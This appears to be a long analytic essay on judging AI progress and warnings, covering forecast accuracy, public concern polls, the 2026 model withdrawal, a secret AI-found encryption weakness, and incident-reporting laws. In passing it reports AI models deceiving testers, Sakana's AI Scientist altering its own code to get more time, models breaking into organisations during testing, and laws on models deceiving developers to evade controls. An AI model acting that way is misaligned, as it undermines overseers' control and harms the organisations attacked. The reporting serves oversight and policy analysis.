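A year of data can make it fairly clear that progress has sped up without showing whether it has doubled. Suppose progress used to run at 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's index. After a year at double speed, the best model would be 13.6 points above the old trend, far more than the error of about four points in a single score. But the difference between a 1.9-fold and a 2.1-fold speed-up would be less than three points, which is smaller than that error. Each new model would have scored only a few points above the last, so none of them might have looked alarming.

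METR's main estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even if all the assumptions behind the index are right, this leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above two. The interval would have to be about 20 times narrower to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Evaluators are unlikely to achieve that, and it would hardly matter if they did, because a company at 1.97 needs much the same precautions as one at 2.03.

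Anthropic could therefore report the probability that it has crossed the threshold, along with the estimate and its range. "About a 40% chance that progress has doubled" would have given readers in August a claim they could act on and later check. The company could also take smaller steps at lower ratios. Outside review might begin at 1.5, so that less would depend on whether an estimate fell just above or below two.

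Who holds the data is a harder problem. Evaluators can't detect a change in pace early if they see only released models, and a company that knows more has reasons to keep it private. Anthropic could partly solve this by giving METR or a government body a dated forecast for each model in training, to be published once the model is no longer at the frontier. That would reveal little of use to competitors, and after a few models outsiders would know whether the company's forecasts tend to be too low.

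## How governments and the public have responded to AI warnings

Few earlier warnings about AI were clearly false, though people who dismiss such warnings often say that researchers and companies have raised too many false alarms. Most of the warnings concerned models that did not exist yet, and others were precautions, not predictions. Some were too vague for any event to prove them wrong, which is a fair but separate complaint. Very little evidence exists on whether years of AI warnings have made people less responsive. Governments acted on a few warnings in 2026, though it is hard to say which features of those warnings influenced them.

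### Were the earlier warnings false?

| Kind of warning | Example | When could it count as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | Software will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten (Geoffrey Hinton, 2016) | When the date passes |
| Conditional warning | AI agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months unless companies spend more time on safeguards (Dario Amodei, September 2026) | When the date passes and companies have not done more |
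| Precaution | OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2 (2019) | If the danger was implausible given what people knew then |

Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Five years later, software was not outperforming radiologists, and hospitals still train them. It is much harder to find a prominent researcher who predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has now passed, and critics who accuse the field of raising false alarms rarely name one.

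Many predictions can't be proven wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, who said that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. That period ends in 2027, but nobody will be able to tell whether humanity has decided. The same collection quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected at least one company to claim that it had built artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check Roose's prediction because it concerns a public claim and has a date.

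Conditional warnings are the most common kind and the hardest to score. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people in five to 20 years, so his forecast can't be shown to be wrong before 2043. Amodei told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Less than two years later, his company could no longer rule out that its newest model helped people do this. His warning about AI's ability therefore looks roughly right, or at least not clearly wrong. No such attack has happened, but he had said only that AI might make one possible for many more people.

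The period covered by Amodei's September warning ends between March and September 2027. Anthropic has since delayed the start of a training run, and OpenAI has tightened its security. If no swarm of agents takes over the internet by then, Amodei could say that companies took his advice, and his critics could say that there was never any danger. He could have prevented that argument by stating in September which safeguards would be enough.

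### What the critics get right

Critics of AI warnings most often cite GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually released the full model and saw no strong evidence of misuse. The company had worried about fake news and spam, not the end of the world, and had delayed the release to find out more. The delay may have been unnecessary, but it did little harm, and people have since used much better text generators to produce both fake news and spam.

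While moderating a discussion in late 2024, Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions of AI safety advocates because companies kept releasing systems and the world kept not ending. The usual reply is that most of the warnings were about later, more capable models. This is true, but someone could say it every year indefinitely. If a person's warnings are always about the next model, they never turn out to be false, but they also give no one a reason to update.

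Some policy proposals damaged the advocates' credibility more than any prediction did. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and wanted developers to withdraw any that they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already published a model above that line, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and nothing terrible followed. The proposal did not predict disaster, but a reader who remembered only the number could understandably think it had.

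Critics also argue that AI companies have a commercial motive for issuing warnings. That is a good reason to ignore a company's dramatic language and look at its evidence, but it doesn't make a conditional warning a false alarm.

### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of harm

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if warnings had generally been exaggerated.

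The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, made the largest errors in forecasting AI progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

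An earlier round of forecasts had gone better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on tests of mathematics and AI research. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%, and the best score was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. One benchmark is limited evidence, but it is uncomfortable that forecasters most underestimated progress on the test closest to a dangerous capability.

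Todd's misses also aren't independent. If AI progress sped up during 2025, as several measures in earlier sections suggest, that one surprise would have made many forecasts too low. A long list of low forecasts is good evidence that people underestimated the pace, but weaker evidence that they are permanently biased and will underestimate it again.

Someone could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still been badly wrong about the harm, because harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how well others defend themselves, and who can use the model.

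The absence of a catastrophe doesn't settle whether a warning was right. Suppose one person gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a year of some dangerous ability appearing, and a sceptic gave 1%. The ability appears early, and a year passes without a catastrophe. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 90% and the sceptic gave it 99%, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 31 such years for the evidence to favour the sceptic by 20 to one.

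Smaller harms happen often enough to test forecasts against. According to ABC News, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 the company disclosed that it had blocked, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. Forecasters could predict how many such cases companies will report in a year, though the count would also rise if companies looked harder.

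*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives forecasts for five areas, including mathematics and video. In each area, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. A company could use the same format for dangerous abilities, so that readers would learn what it expected as well as what it feared.

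### Is the public tired of warnings?

American adults don't seem tired of AI warnings. For *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, beginning the day after Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

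But a single poll can't show fatigue, which is a change over time. Concern could have fallen from 75% a year earlier or risen from 50%. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls of this size is about 4.1 points. Concern would have to be at 59% or less in a later poll before anyone could be confident that it had dropped.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. It jumped after the release of ChatGPT, then stayed almost level for two years while the warnings continued.

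A cry-wolf effect should have lowered the figure, but it hardly moved. The warnings didn't raise it either. Perhaps people were becoming less responsive while they had more to worry about, or perhaps most of those who could be persuaded had already made up their minds in 2023. The series also ends before the busiest year of warnings, and it measures how concerned people feel, which can differ from how they respond. Nurses in the hospital studies, for example, complained bitterly about alarms but still answered the severe ones quickly.

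Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

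Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every experimental condition, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against Sarah Shoker's complaint about the September warnings, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present problems. But the experiment only measured concern in the minutes after people read a headline, and the effect could be different in a legislature, where time is scarcer.

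Hoes and Gilardi also showed that a warning could still change the attitudes of people who had presumably heard others before. But they did not set out to study fatigue, and they measured attitudes after brief exposure, not behaviour after a long run of warnings that came to nothing. No published study seems to measure whether people respond less to AI warnings after hearing many of them, so any claim about whether the public has stopped listening is a guess.

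Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a warning about a new model or unrelated technology news every week for two months. Everyone would then read the same well-supported warning and get a chance to act on it, for instance by writing to a representative. If about 60% of the comparison group acted, the study would need roughly 1,530 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points. It would be smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's study. Testing officials or evaluators would be more useful, but recruiting 3,000 of them would be much harder.

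### Getting used to small signs

People can also become less responsive without any warning being false. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, and too early, so everyone else correctly dismisses it. When the technology improves, the same concern is hard to raise again because people have learned that only cranks take it seriously.

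They think something similar happens to researchers. AI models have already deceived the people testing them, and Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. These systems were too weak to be dangerous, so researchers got used to the behaviour. Each new case is only slightly worse than the last, so there may never be one that shocks everyone.

The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the change of slope in the opening section, where each model looked ordinary next to the one before. The evidence for it is a list of incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares think should have caused more alarm than they did. Nobody measured researchers' concern before and after these incidents. People may also have reacted mildly because a mild reaction was right, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede about the very first alarms.

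In summer 2026, OpenAI paused some training and began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. These responses suggest that the companies had not become indifferent to incidents of this size. However, they responded this strongly only after a model had broken into someone else's computers, and some observers played the incidents down because people had switched off some of the guardrails.

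One defence against this kind of drift is to compare each incident with a fixed description instead of with the previous incident. A research team could write down now what behaviour would make it stop a project, and reread that list after each new case. If the team starts softening the list, its standards may be drifting.

### June 2026: early access and a forced withdrawal

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. It came about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, although the timing alone doesn't show that the model prompted it. The order applied to future models in general and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

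Early access addresses a weakness in the warnings described so far by letting officials test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. It changes little for people outside government. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how many models the government has tested, what it found, or whether it has ever raised a false alarm.

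On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

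The withdrawal was the fastest and most forceful official response of the year. It applied to two models and required one specific action, which the department had the legal power to enforce. Outsiders could see that the models had been withdrawn and later restored, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the danger justified the withdrawal.

The models' return doesn't show that the withdrawal was a false alarm. Officials might have learned that the danger was smaller than they feared, Anthropic might have satisfied them with new safeguards, or the government might have changed its mind. Each would imply a different lesson about when to withdraw a model. Even a short public explanation afterwards would have been very valuable, since people along the South Carolina coast stayed willing to evacuate partly because they could see why the first hurricane had missed them.

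### December 2026: a secret discovery about encryption

The year's most unusual warning was about the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret. It involved two AI companies, three US agencies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and most of the events took place within a week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on a theoretical quantum attack on two new encryption standards |
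| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | The NCSC confirms that this discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries |

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and worked with it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so only the ability to find them was new.

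Governments and companies have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should also resist attack by future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to list the algorithms they use, modernise their key management systems, and deal with equipment they can't update. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the guidance includes removing several unapproved encryption methods, some of which websites commonly use.

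The agencies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged some operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Both statements can be true because a long job may have to start before the danger is urgent. Replacing encryption takes years, and an attacker can record secret messages today and read them once a method of breaking them exists.

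### Who could check it?

Almost nobody outside government and the two companies could tell whether the warning reflected a real jump in AI capability. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government would not identify the broken encryption and that the experts who could explain the situation kept quiet. He thinks cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to talk, because upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

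The secrecy caused a misunderstanding. Otto's article linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's research of 30 November, which concerned two of the post-quantum standards themselves. A reader who accepted that link might have concluded that the new encryption was the broken kind and put off switching to it, the opposite of what the agencies wanted.

The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared this up within a day. He told journalists that the secret discovery affected other algorithms, "currently in use", and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had already judged that the published research was no reason to change anyone's timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). In two days,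 the agency had distinguished an AI discovery that threatened current encryption systems from one that looked similar in the headlines but did not threaten their replacements.

Whitehouse's confirmation is useful, but it may not be fully independent. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how the agency had checked the mathematics. His confirmation is strong if British experts worked through the proof themselves, but it adds little new evidence if they mainly trusted American experts who had done so.

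There is a good case for keeping the algorithms secret, since naming them would tell attackers where to look. The companies could still make their claim easier to check later by publishing a digital fingerprint of their dated technical reports now and the reports themselves once most systems have switched. Readers could then confirm that the companies knew what they said they knew, provided the fingerprinting method isn't one of the broken algorithms.

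The speed of the government's response is also impossible to judge, because Anthropic and OpenAI dated the discoveries only to "recent months" and withheld the exact timeline. The government could have taken a week to warn the public or most of a year. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the warning the day it was issued. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional.

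Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA had also already made the AI companies shut down their cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. The companies argue that testing finds weaknesses while defenders still have time to fix them, and that ending it won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. The NSA's worry is reasonable, because a model that can find such flaws is dangerous. But if reporting a discovery leads to a company's research programme being shut down, other companies have a reason to look less carefully or report more slowly.

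### Why did some warnings lead to action?

In their September speeches, Amodei and Altman had the world's attention and asked for slower AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted slowing down because he worried that China would gain an advantage. The companies took some steps of their own, but no government had ordered a slowdown by early December.

Four features might explain the difference: a specific claim, confirmation by someone else, a sacrifice by whoever gives the warning, and a named action. In December, eight companies supported the government's advice a day before the NCSC confirmed the discovery, so its confirmation can't have persuaded them. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their accelerated switch three days after the government acted, so this sacrifice probably didn't persuade officials, unless the companies had promised it privately.

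The public claim was not very specific either, because nobody outside knew which algorithms were affected, but officials had seen the details. Specific evidence may need to reach only the few people who decide, with everyone else following their lead. This works as long as people trust those few, and a government that issued several such warnings without ever releasing the evidence would lose that trust.

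Naming a specific action seems the most important of the four. Anthropic could obey an order to withdraw two models, and a network operator can list its algorithms. It is much less clear what anyone should do when warned that humanity could lose control of its future. Amodei outlined a plan, but it needed rival companies and governments to agree with one another, whereas a network operator can start right away on its own.

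The December warning also had an advantage most AI warnings lack, because officials only had to speed up an existing plan. Earlier that year, the United States had moved its federal deadline for post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, and a rule requiring it in new national security purchases was due to start on 1 January. In June, the Commerce Department had legal power over a single company. For a future warning about biology, preparing a plan now might do more to prompt action than refining the warning.

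A few cases can't prove what caused a response. Suppose that none of the four features matters and each is present in half of all warnings, independently of the others. Any three warnings that led to action would still have a 41% chance of all sharing at least one feature by coincidence. These cases are also well known because they led to action, and a specific, confirmed warning that officials ignored would probably have gone unrecorded. General warnings may also work slowly, by making officials readier to act when something definite arrives.

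### What incident reports could add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply some of the missing cases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

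With a 72-hour deadline, officials hear about a problem sooner, but the company may know only that something went wrong, so more of its reports will turn out to be minor. After 15 days the company should know much more, but other companies may have run into the same problem in the meantime. A short first notice followed by a full report would give officials both an early warning and the details.

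California's law requires developers to report incidents in which someone steals or tampers with a model, or a developer loses control of one, and a person is hurt or killed as a result. They must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk. Even if no one is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers are learning to ignore small signs like this deception, but the law requires developers to report it whether or not anyone is alarmed.

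Rules that require companies to report incidents can miss capability jumps, though. The encryption discoveries hurt nobody and involved no deception, so they probably would not have required a report. The July break-ins might not have either, because they happened during testing and apparently injured no one. A more useful rule for noticing jumps would also require a company to report privately when a model does something dangerous that its last evaluation suggested it could not do.

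Officials could then sort the reports with a common form recording what the model did, which safeguards people had switched off, whether anyone outside the company had reproduced the result, and what the company wanted others to do. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta break-ins would have been far easier to compare on such a form than in three separate announcements. An office that received the reports could also group those about the same flaw and assign each one a level, with a named person to respond, as hospitals do with NEWS2.

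After a few years, the office would have a count of how many reports proved serious and how many did not, which nobody in AI has now. The count would still leave out anything companies failed to notice or chose not to report. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could look for unreported cases by comparing a sample of a company's internal logs with the reports it filed.
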